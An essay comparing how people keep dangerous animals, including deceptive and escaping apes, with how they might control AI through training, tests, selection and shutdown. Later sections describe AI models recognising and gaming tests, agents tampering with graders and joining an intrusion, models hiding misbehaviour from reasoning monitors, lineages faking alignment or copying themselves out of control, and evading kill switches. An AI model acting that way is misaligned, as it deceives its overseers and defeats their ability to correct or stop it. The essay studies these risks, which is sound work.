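The United States went further with the Big Cat Public Safety Act, which became law in December 2022. It bans private ownership of lions, tigers, leopards, jaguars, cheetahs, cougars and their hybrids. People who already had such cats could keep them if they registered them by June 2023, but they can't breed them or acquire more. Licensed exhibitors can still keep big cats, but they can't let the public touch them. The ban on contact should also reduce breeding, because cubs are safe to handle for only a few months,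 so businesses that sold photographs with them constantly needed new ones.

It is too early to tell from the number of deaths whether the ban works. Suppose privately owned big cats had been killing one person every two years. Even if the ban had changed nothing, there would be a 14% chance of no deaths in the four years since the ban. The number of privately owned big cats will fall slowly, because a captive tiger can live for about 20 years. The law covers only big cats, so someone who wants a dangerous pet may be able to buy a bear or a chimpanzee instead.

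Barriers work by controlling where the animal can go, so people have to plan them well and build them stronger than the animal. Most of that planning happens before the animal arrives, and afterwards the keeper mainly has to keep the doors shut. A ban requires no advantage over the animal, because it restricts would-be buyers. But it doesn't contain the animals that people already own, which may need secure enclosures for decades.

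## Animals that plan around their keepers

Great apes probably come closer to their keepers in planning than any other kept animal. A wall that holds a tiger may not hold an ape, because an ape can work out how to climb it or open its gate. A few apes have also behaved differently when nobody seemed to be watching, which is a problem for any method that relies on observing the animal.

### Planning, concealment and deception

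Planning, or acting now for the sake of a later result, is easy to confuse with habit. A dog that fetches its lead every evening may be planning a walk, or it may be repeating an action that has led to walks before. The best evidence of planning is therefore the first time an animal prepares for something in a new way, since no earlier reward for that action can explain it.

An animal can conceal its behaviour from others without understanding what they can see. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* reports that macaques mated at a distance from other macaques but didn't systematically use the screens researchers had provided. They may have learned only that mating goes more smoothly when the others are far away.

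Deception means misleading another animal or person, often by using a normally honest behaviour. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, give the example of a raven that seems to hide food while keeping it in its beak. The raven may only have learned how onlookers react to what they see, without any idea of what they believe. Psychologists call this behaviour reading. An animal that only reads behaviour can still mislead a keeper, but it probably needs experience of similar situations first.

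### Santino's stones

Santino was a male chimpanzee at Sweden's Furuvik Zoo, which opens to the general public only in summer. In 1997 he began throwing unusually large numbers of stones at visitors. Keepers cleaning his island found five piles of stones on the shore facing the visitors' area, so one keeper hid and watched him in the mornings. He was taking stones from the moat and piling them up hours before he threw them. The next year he also began breaking pieces off the island's concrete surface.

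Osvath (2009), in *Spontaneous planning for future stone throwing by a male chimpanzee*, took Santino's stone gathering as evidence of foresight. The chimpanzee was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them, so he didn't seem to be gathering them out of anger he already felt.

Male chimpanzees normally throw things when they display dominance. *Stone-Throwing Chimp Thinks Ahead* (Balter 2012) reports that some researchers thought Santino was just repeating learned responses to visitors. Nobody had recorded how he made the first pile, and he might have left stones on the shore for some other reason and later found them handy. Osvath and Karvonen reply that such learning can't easily explain the long delays or the missiles made of concrete. The delay seems the stronger point, because a reward reinforces behavior best when it comes immediately, and Santino threw the stones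 hours after gathering them.

Osvath and Karvonen watched Santino from the first guided visit of 2010 to see how the throwing started each year. Three times, he displayed aggressively and picked up pieces of concrete, and the guide moved the group back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked slowly towards them without displaying, stopped to bite an apple he had found in the water, and then suddenly threw.

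The next day he displayed twice more, and the group backed away both times. After they left, he carried a heap of hay from the indoor enclosure, put it eight metres from the visitors' area and placed projectiles under it. An hour later he was sitting beside the hay when the group came back, and he threw one of the hidden projectiles without warning. As far as the keepers and researchers knew, nobody had seen hay on the island or found him hiding stones before.

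The guide used Santino's display as a warning sign, much as SeaWorld's trainers watched for signs of aggression. Each time the guide acted on it, Santino lost his target, so ordinary operant conditioning could have taught him to stop displaying, without any intention to deceive. Any animal may learn to drop a warning sign this way if its keeper reliably acts on it. The hay is harder to explain by conditioning, because Santino hid projectiles under it before hiding them had ever helped him.

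Over the season, the researchers recovered 46 projectiles, of which 35 were hidden under hay, behind logs or behind a rock. If each had been equally likely to be hidden or visible, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.0005. That figure overstates the evidence because the projectiles weren't independent, with fifteen coming from six heaps of hay. Santino also displayed before seven of eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, but before none of the eight throws from hiding places.

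Osvath and Karvonen don't claim that Santino understood what visitors knew, since understanding their line of sight would have been enough. Their evidence comes from one animal on seven days of one season, and they directly saw him hide projectiles only four times. He threw nothing in 2011, after a hip injury. His behaviour suggests that a chimpanzee can prepare an ambush, but it doesn't show how many chimpanzees would.

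### Two orangutans who got out

The fullest account of Fu Manchu, an orangutan at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, comes from Radiolab's *Fu Manchu* (2010). In the interview, his former head keeper, Jerry Stones, recalls events from about 40 years earlier. One autumn, keepers found Fu Manchu and four other orangutans in the elm trees near the elephant building. A door between their moat and a furnace room was open, and Stones assumed that someone had forgotten to lock it. When it happened again, he threatened to fire the next person responsible. A few days later, the staff watched from a hill as Fu Manchu fiddled with the door until it popped open.

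The keepers then searched the enclosure every day for sticks and other possible tools, but the orangutans still got out. Eventually Stones saw a piece of wire shining at the corner of Fu Manchu's mouth. It was about four inches long and bent to fit inside his lower lip. According to a magazine account quoted in *Did an orangutan learn to pick locks*, Fu Manchu had forced the bottom of the door back and used the wire to slip the latch, so he hadn't really picked the lock.

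The story of Fu Manchu's escape is still told, but accounts disagree on the date. Stones dated it to 1966 or 1967, while Neme's *Orangutan Houdini Author's Note* gives October 1968. Born Free USA's *Exotic Incident #608* lists it under 2003, several years after Fu Manchu died.

Rob Shumaker, a primatologist, told Radiolab that he couldn't prove Fu Manchu was deceiving anyone but had no doubt that he was. A simpler explanation for why the ape kept the wire in his mouth is that he needed both hands to climb. The timing of the escapes is also weak evidence of deception, because keepers would have stopped any attempt they saw, so only unseen attempts could succeed.

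According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ape Keepers Go Undercover to Stem Escapes* (1985), Ken Allen, an orangutan at San Diego Zoo, first got out on 13 June 1985, five days after moving to a new enclosure. The zoo raised the wall by four feet, but on 24 July he climbed out again, and staff found him throwing rocks at another orangutan. A curator thought he was too clever to try anything in front of uniformed keepers, so the zoo decided to dress keepers he didn't know as tourists and have them watch him.

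The Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist* describes how this worked. Fernando Covarrubias, a keeper in ordinary clothes, hid behind rocks from 10 a.m. At 3:45 p.m., Ken Allen stretched across the seven-foot moat, with his hands on one wall and his feet on the other, and inched up. At the top his arm brushed a newly installed electric wire, and he paused, then climbed back down.

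The disguise revealed Ken Allen's route, but it doesn't show that he behaved differently around uniformed keepers, because nobody had counted his attempts when they were nearby. He also may not have noticed Covarrubias. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Ken Allen, Escape Artist Extraordinaire* says the zoo also had rock climbers check the walls, but they found no way out and he escaped again. The escapes ended only after the zoo removed every finger and toe hold, according to California Sun's *The orangutan who couldn’t be contained*.

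### Dogs and forbidden food

Experiments with dogs offer larger samples but test only whether an animal breaks a rule more often when a person can't see. *Canine perspective-taking*, a review, describes one by Kaminski and colleagues in which a person forbade dogs to take some food. The dogs stole significantly more in a dark room than when separate spotlights lit the person and the food. When the researchers varied the two lights separately, the dogs responded to light on the food but not to light on the person. This counts against the idea that the dogs were bolder simply because they couldn't see the person.

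A 2025 experiment, *Canine perspective taking*, tested whether dogs would avoid being seen by someone they could only hear. The dogs first saw a woman chopping carrots at a table from which she could see one plate of food but not another. Later they heard chopping without seeing her, and 28 of 36 went first to the plate she couldn't have seen from the table. If the dogs had chosen at random, 28 or more would have picked that plate in about one of every 1,700 experiments. The plate was closer to the noise, so the dogs weren't just keeping away from her. Dogs that heard street noise instead showed no such preference.

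Other results are less clear. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer*, a 2024 study, dogs didn't prefer to steal food that a barrier hid from the person, though they were slower to steal when she was in the room. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* (Neilands, Hassall and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures of eyes slowed dogs no more than pictures of flowers did. The review also describes a test in which sight hounds, sled dogs and other independent workers tended to steal first from behind an opaque barrier, while shepherds and retrievers had no preference. The test measured which piece of food the dogs took first, not whether they took any, so it doesn't show that shepherds are more honest.

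Dogs' obedience depends partly on whether a person is present, and perhaps on what that person can see. Thousands of years of living with people haven't changed this. A keeper who only watches openly will tend to overestimate how well a dog obeys when it is alone.

### Redesign, extra barriers and shooting

Zoos often learn how an ape can escape only when it does, but they can then change the enclosure and pass on what they learned. Guidelines from AAP (2019), a Dutch rescue centre, warn that chimpanzees are "excellent escape artists" and advise keepers to limit trees and structures that would extend their jumps. They allow electric fencing only as a supporting barrier. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries similarly says that zoos generally shouldn't rely on electrified wires alone. A shock may not deter an ape, as it barely seemed to affect Ken Allen when he first encountered such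 a wire.

Furuvik had no second barrier when its chimpanzees escaped on 14 December 2022. Furuvik's *The external investigation of the chimpanzee escape is concluded* (2023) explains that a keeper forgot to close a door after working in an empty area, and two others missed the open door when they checked the locks. Once out of their enclosure, the chimpanzees could leave the building because they knew how to use door and window handles. Their ability to plan, or at least to use handles, mattered only after people had made three mistakes.

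Three chimpanzees reached the park. Staff shot two of them there, and later shot two more that kept climbing in and out of the building's windows. The zoo had ruled out tranquillisers, which can take 10 to 20 minutes to work and would have left the animals free to move in the meantime. The Local's *Another escaped chimpanzee dies Furuviksparken zoo confirms* (2022) reports that staff found Santino's body inside the chimpanzee house.

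Osvath, who had known the chimpanzees for years, told the BBC (*Sweden Furuvik zoo*) that they posed no real danger and that he wouldn't have feared for his life. But Travis also knew Charla Nash when he attacked her, and Scientific American reported in 2009 that Santino had killed the zoo's only other male. Strangers in the park and at a nearby hotel would have known even less about how to behave around a chimpanzee.

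Afterwards, Furuvik removed the window handles and required two keepers to tick off every lock on a checklist. It also planned window grids and extra latches on the outside of the doors. These changes should help, but the measures the zoo took after two locking incidents in 2020 and 2021 evidently weren't enough.

### Why most apes stay in

The available counts give little idea of how often apes get out. BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history* cites a Washington Post analysis of 130 years of news reports, which found 134 escapes, 17 of them by monkeys and apes. The analysis counted only animals that left the zoo's grounds, so it would exclude an orangutan that climbed out of its enclosure and wandered among the visitors. It also doesn't include the number of apes kept in zoos, so it can't be used to calculate an escape rate.

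An article from the University of Salford (2016) argues that escapes are rare given how many animals are kept. It assumes 10,000 zoos with about 100 enclosures each, which makes 365 million enclosure-days a year (the article misprints this as 3.65 million). But most of those enclosures hold animals that will never try to open a latch, so the total is almost no use for judging how often apes escape. The cases of Santino, Fu Manchu and Ken Allen became famous because they were unusual, and nobody knows how many other apes have tried something similar and failed.

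Containment mostly holds, probably in part because keepers at different zoos can share what they learn and apes can't. Suppose 50 zoos have moats with the same flaw, and the apes at each have a 2% chance of discovering it in any year, so that on average one group finds it each year. Zoos that share reports can fix the other 49 moats after a single escape, but if the apes could share the discovery before the zoos acted, all 50 groups could escape. Apes in the same enclosure do benefit from each other's discoveries, as the four orangutans that followed Fu Manchu did.

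Apes also can't recruit help from outside. Ken Allen had a fan club, and people wore T-shirts calling for his release, but he couldn't ask them for a tool. When workers accidentally left a crowbar in his enclosure, his mate Vickie tried to pry open a window with it. If the apes had been able to talk to their sympathisers, they might have got a tool without relying on the workers' mistake.

Most escaped apes have nowhere better to go. One of Ken Allen's keepers remarked that the orangutan didn't know "a thing more about Borneo than you or I". Neme writes that Fu Manchu typically sat by the building and waited for his keepers, and one of the Furuvik chimpanzees went back indoors by itself in the cold. The Navy dolphin Scanner, by contrast, left with wild dolphins that could show him where to live and feed. An ape with nowhere to go is easier to recover and may be less determined to leave, but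 its enclosure is no stronger.

Keepers can usually redesign an enclosure faster than an ape can find new ways out of it, though the San Diego Zoo needed several attempts to contain Ken Allen. The zoo could learn from each failure because his escapes did little harm and were obvious once they happened, and because it could keep him in a basement cage while it rebuilt the exhibit. Learning from failure would have worked much less well if he had hurt someone on his first escape, or had been able to return unnoticed each time.

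All four conditions applied to these apes, so the cases can't show which matters most. But the keepers didn't need to foresee every escape. They out-planned the apes largely by finding out afterwards what had gone wrong and fixing it. In the meantime, they limited the damage by controlling the animals' space and, at Furuvik, by using guns.

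## Whether the evidence from breeding and training carries over to AI

Developers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line. They train it, adjusting it again and again so that it scores better on examples and tests, much as Belyaev's team bred foxes that scored better with a gloved hand. To take comfort from the resemblance, one needs an argument like this:

1. By selecting on behaviour they could observe, people made some animals safe enough to live with.
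2. AI training also selects on behaviour that people can observe.
3. The conditions that made selection work on animals also hold for AI.
4. So training can make AI safe enough too.

The conclusion is only that training can work, so a few bad models wouldn't refute it. But a long history of breeding animals supports that conclusion only for animals, and whether it holds for AI depends on how AI training works.

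### The case for the comparison

People live with dogs even though dogs don't understand why biting is wrong and can't judge whether the rule against it is a good one. Dogs follow the rule because of their breeding and training. Some philosophers therefore think developers needn't build machines with a conscience. They think it would be enough to train reliable behaviour, use each system only for tasks it suits, and hold its owner responsible for any harm.

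Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people use contraception. Our ancestors acquired desires that usually led to children, and we still pursue those desires when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in the same way, producing systems whose goals lead to the intended behavior during training but to different behavior afterwards.

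Defenders of the breeding comparison point out, fairly, that breeders and AI developers choose both the conditions and the test, while nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. People bred dogs to get on with people, and mostly succeeded. But choosing the conditions doesn't guarantee that the result will carry over to new ones. Trainers who taught dogs to find a pure explosive ingredient also chose the conditions, and most of their dogs missed the ingredient in at least one mixture.

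Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will act as natural selection on AI systems. The systems vary, people copy some more than others, and the copies inherit the originals' features. These are the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection. Since natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects selfish AI systems to displace the rest.

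In *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but has mostly produced meek animals. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so they can weed out the ones that behave badly. The danger would come if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision.

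Boudry and Friederich argue that competition needn't produce selfishness. This is weaker than claiming that training can make AI safe enough. They don't claim that human control over selection makes a system safe. An army could select AI weapons for lethality, and the weapons would still count as domesticated.

### What breeding achieved

Selection made foxes friendly and dogs attentive to people, but it didn't give either species human goals. Boudry concedes this in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, noting that cattle, sheep and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding. He writes that an AI system should never resist being switched off or reprogrammed, and offers developers the example of a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten. No breeder has come close to producing such an animal, so Boudry's own standard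 for safe AI is higher than the animal evidence can support.

Keepers castrated bulls and built fences, as well as using breeding, to make animals safe enough. Cattle still kill some farmers every year. People tolerate this partly because the deaths come one at a time, which gives farmers a chance to learn from them. If every farm had identical cows that were harmless for thousands of years and then all attacked at once, the average number of deaths per year could be the same, but farmers would have no early cases to learn from. Copies of an AI model are identical in this sense, so they all share any fault.

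Affection for people might not be enough in a more capable agent either. A dog that loves its owner would probably prefer that the owner never went to work, but the dog can't do much about that.

### How training changes a model

A language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and score the attempts.

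At each step a computer calculates the loss, *L*, which is larger the worse the model did. It also calculates how much the loss would change if each weight, *w*, increased slightly. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the sensitivity of the loss to that weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the sensitivity is 2 and *η* is 0.0001, the weight falls by 0.0002. This method is called gradient descent.

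Gradient descent is more precise than selective breeding. It adjusts each weight according to how much that weight contributed to the error, and it can do this many thousands of times while training one model. A breeder can see that a fox is friendly but not which gene variants made it so, and can only choose whether to let the whole fox breed.

Training on text also gives a model concepts that breeders could never breed into an animal. A dog inherits no idea of what its owner would want in an unfamiliar situation, but a language model can describe what its developers want. Developers can then try to train the model to act on that description rather than on whatever cues earned a good score. This is probably the best reason to think training could work better than breeding, though an agent can know what someone wants and still do something else.

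The precision of training helps only to the extent that the score measures what the developers want. When a model earns a high score on a task, training makes everything it did in that attempt more likely, including things the developers would have objected to had they noticed.

The effect on untested behaviour follows the same logic as in breeding. Let *T* be the score on a test and *B* some other behaviour, each with its own list of sensitivities to all the weights. For a small step that raises *T*, the change in *B* is proportional to

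|∇*T*| × |∇*B*| × cos *θ*

where ∇*T* and ∇*B* are the two lists, treated as arrows with a length and a direction, and *θ* is the angle between them. If the arrows are equally long, *B* changes by cos *θ* times as much as *T*. So cos *θ* does the job that the genetic correlation *r* did for the foxes. At zero, training on the test leaves *B* alone, and below zero it pushes *B* the other way. Developers can estimate cos *θ* for any behaviour they know how to score, but not for behaviour that appears only in situations nobody has thought of.

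The computer scientist Joanna Bryson dislikes the comparison for a different reason. *Engineering and Responsibility* (Bryson, 2025) argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for what evolves. A farmer can partly blame a bull's nature for its temper, but that excuse is weaker for developers, who choose the training data, the scoring and the release date.

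### Side effects of selection

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment closer to breeding than most AI training is. Each population had 20 AI agents that used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's.

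In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. At the start they used about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost 209 units a round and would use up its opening balance of 1,000 in five rounds. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, although nobody had selected against accuracy. In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%.

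The likely reason is that agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Rewording alone can't explain the fall in accuracy, because accuracy, if anything, rose in populations where the researchers replaced agents at random. The agents weren't gaming the rules either, because they had no memory and nobody had told them how the market worked.

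That side effect was easy to predict, but others have been surprising. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same training didn't have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code for a class, so the model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code as well as how to write it. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by El and Zou, in which agents trained to win an audience's approval behaved more harmfully.

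Emergent misalignment resembles the disputed domestication syndrome, but the evidence for it is much better. AI researchers can train copies of one model on different data and compare the results, whereas the fox researchers began with animals that fur farmers had already selected. The side effects in AI are also more serious than physical changes such as floppy ears. But if developers notice the problem, they can restore a copy of the model saved before the training, which breeders can't do with a herd.

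### Who decides what gets copied

In a 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domestic and feral AI, but they find it much more reassuring.

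Their main objection is that people bred animals for traits that have no bearing on control, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". The objection understates how much breeders cared about temperament, but is right that nobody has deliberately bred an animal to outthink its keeper.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. The example suggests that skill alone doesn't produce a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that write and run their own code.

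The two sides also disagree about how much control people have now. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the more successful versions produce more offspring. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people still choose the coding tests that determine success, as a maize breeder chooses which plants to keep.

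Boudry seems right about that system, but his argument is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. The original developer can't recall the copies, and other people can retrain them for any purpose, including evading filters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who bred them for many different traits rather than towards a single selfish type. But most of those breeders had to live beside their animals, while someone who retrains a model to deceive strangers doesn't have to live with the result and can copy the model far faster than anyone can breed dogs.

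HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". People have never had that much control over pigs or cats, both of which have large feral populations. Boudry expects some AI systems to escape supervision eventually. He predicts a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

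### Tests that a model can recognise

Controlling reproduction is useful only if the breeder can tell which animals to keep. The fox breeders were able to tell because their pups couldn't recognise that they were being tested.

AI models can often tell when someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that checks models for deception, found that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly, which means it can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

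More recent cases involve the scoring itself. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models continued to misbehave but hid it.

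Developers can overestimate a model's safety if it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks where it has the chance, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.5%. If a later version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.05%. The model will look ten times safer, even though its behaviour outside the tests hasn't changed.

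Boudry and Friederich argue that an agent that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection producing the selfishness, but it gives no reason to rely on the tests. A model can behave differently in a test without being selfish if it has learned which behaviour gets scored, just as Clever Hans learned to watch the questioner's head without meaning to fool anyone.

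Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that AI models only appear to deceive. A moth whose markings fool predators leaves more offspring, while a deployed model gains nothing by misleading a user. But during training, an answer that fools the grader earns a high score, and gradient descent makes similar answers more likely. Even if Boudry is right that nothing in the model wants to deceive, the developer still has a test result that doesn't predict what the model will do.

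Developers have some advantages over breeders. They can run one model through 10,000 situations, resetting it each time, while a whale trainer doing five sessions a day would need more than five years to reach that number. They can also disguise tests as ordinary work and examine the calculations inside the model. If all 10,000 results are clean, the rule used earlier for animals puts the risk below about 3 in 10,000 per task. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both.

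### When penalties favour evasion

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments when a formal model would have been more useful. Lo and Zhao have since built a formal model in which humans and AI systems affect each other's growth.

The basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances in the same lineage inherit a probability, *f*, of doing "aligned" work, which helps people but takes a fraction *c* of the resources that the instance could have used to make more copies. In each generation, a shock such as an infrastructure failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. People then restore aligned instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*.

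Selection favours the lineage that grows fastest over the long run. If people offer restoration but no other reward, and *s* is above one half, the favoured share of aligned work is

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it.

In this model, helping people works as insurance for a lineage, putting it at a disadvantage in normal times but helping it recover after a shock. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.9, a lineage that can't restore itself does best if 28% of its work is aligned. If it can do a fifth as much to restore itself as people can, the best share falls to 3%, and at a little under a quarter it reaches zero. Falconers have a similar problem with birds that can feed themselves.

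Lo and Zhao then leave out shocks and rewards and let people control copying directly. When people judge an instance to be self-directed, they cut its number of copies by a fraction *π*, the replication penalty. They misjudge both self-directed and compliant instances with probability *ε*. Two further types avoid the penalty altogether. "Display" instances incur a disadvantage by making themselves look aligned, and "escape" instances incur one by copying themselves outside human control.

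The table gives each type's growth relative to a self-directed instance with no penalty. It uses Lo and Zhao's example, in which *c* and *ε* are both 0.10 and the penalties are 0.15 for display and 0.20 for escape.

| Type | Growth | *π* = 0.1 | *π* = 0.3 | *π* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − *ε*)*π* | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − *c*)(1 − *επ*) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
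| Display | 1 − cost of display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 1 − cost of escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The self-direction type grows fastest under a weak penalty, compliance under a moderate one, and display under a severe one. In this example, compliance grows fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

Severe penalties backfire because people sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake but never catch fakers. If people halved their error rate to 5%, complying would work better than faking at any penalty above about 0.11. If faking were harder than complying, and people caught fakers at least as often as they wrongly punished compliant instances, complying would work better at every penalty. But if faking were easier than complying and people never caught it, no penalty, however severe, would favour compliance.

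The view that control over reproduction is decisive has a problem when selection rewards looking aligned. People still decide which instances to copy, but they fill the population with self-directed ones because those look aligned.

Any compliance people achieve may not last once they lose control of how AIs are copied. If they then restored all instances equally and gave no rewards, a lineage that copied itself 5% less per generation because of its alignment would shrink, relative to a self-directed lineage, to about 8% of its original size after 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao estimate that one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations, so this could happen within a human lifetime.

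Lo and Zhao's model provides stronger evidence that strong penalties can backfire than that they will. Nobody has measured the costs and error rates in the model, and Lo and Zhao present its thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also leave out much of what companies do when they choose between AI systems, and the possibility that those systems plan how to influence their own selection.

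### How well the description of AI has aged

The philosophical case for domesticating AI had taken shape by 2022, when it was reasonable to describe AI agents as limited to narrow tasks. The argument also assumed that agents couldn't reflect on the rules they followed, and it cited doubts that language models understood language at all.

The claim about narrow tasks is now out of date. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to extend their model and derive several of its mathematical results, which no domesticated animal could do. They also report that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a famous open problem about fluid flow.

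The claim about reflection is harder to judge. Current models can give reasons for and against a rule and object to an instruction. Philosophers may deny that this is moral agency, but in practice it makes the models very different from dogs. An agent that can reason about a rule can also interpret it in ways its trainers never considered, and may act on those interpretations in situations that no test covered.

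The proposals about responsibility have held up better because they don't depend on AI being limited. Lawmakers could apply strict liability or ownership bans to AI systems, as they do to dangerous animals. But suing an owner requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to the system.

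## When the controlled agent plans better than its keeper

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares people to "somebody who has this really cute tiger cub". He told CBS News in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* that they should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. He put the chance that AI takes over at 10% to 20%, but also called the figure a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

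The tiger cub comparison is a fair warning against judging a powerful agent by how it behaved while it was weak. Travis the chimpanzee was also easier to control when he was young. But the comparison understates Hinton's worry, because no keeper has ever had to control an animal that planned better than he did. A grown tiger is stronger than its owner but plans much less well, so a wall and a locked door will hold it. *KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks AI will probably be far better than people at almost every intellectual task within a decade.

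### Electricity, hardware and deployment

Keepers control their animals' food, space and breeding. People today control the equivalents for AI systems, which are electricity, computer hardware and deployment (the decision to release a model and run copies of it).

People may not need to plan better than an AI system to control what it needs to run. A guard can cut the power to a building without understanding what the computers inside are doing. The largest models also run on specialised chips that very few factories can make, in data centres that need cooling and repairs. A system that got rid of the people who do this work would soon stop running, unless it had robots to replace them.

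However, a model is also a file, and a connection that carries ten gigabits a second can copy a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. If people have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each of 100 copies, independently of the others, their chance of deleting them all is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A single surviving copy can make another hundred, so deleting 99 of 100 copies achieves much less than recapturing 99 of 100 escaped zoo animals.

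Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, expects millions or billions of small, self-contained AI agents to operate freely in the world, and calls kill switches "both counterproductive and futile". Whether he is right depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. If it needs a large data centre, it could be copied to only a few places, and governments could watch all of them. If an office server is enough, controlling hardware would give people very little control over the system.

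Speed also favours the system. If it works 100 times as fast as a person, it gets more than three months of work done in the day it takes a committee to meet. Engineers can build cut-outs that disconnect a system automatically, but they have to decide in advance what will trigger the cut-outs, and a good planner may work out which triggers to avoid.

Somebody also has to be willing to use the switch. In *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports that Hinton thinks AI may one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Ken Allen the orangutan had a fan club but couldn't ask it for a tool, whereas an AI system can talk to both its sympathisers and the guard.

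People may also come to depend on the system so much that they can't afford to turn it off. Suppose switching it off costs *C*, and leaving it on carries a probability *p* of a disaster that costs *D*. If nothing else matters, switching off is worthwhile only when

*p* > *C*/*D*

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion (*D*). While the system is a convenience and switching it off would cost $10 billion (*C*), people should switch it off if they think the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. Once banks and hospitals run on it and *C* is $2 trillion, the threshold is 20%. The system can then stay on without defeating the switch, as long as it remains useful and doesn't give people strong evidence that it's dangerous. Myanmar's timber company has a milder version of this problem, since it would lose its elephants' work if it put them behind steel barriers.

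People can keep *C* low by maintaining ways to run hospitals and power grids without AI, but they have to pay for these backups even in years when nothing goes wrong.

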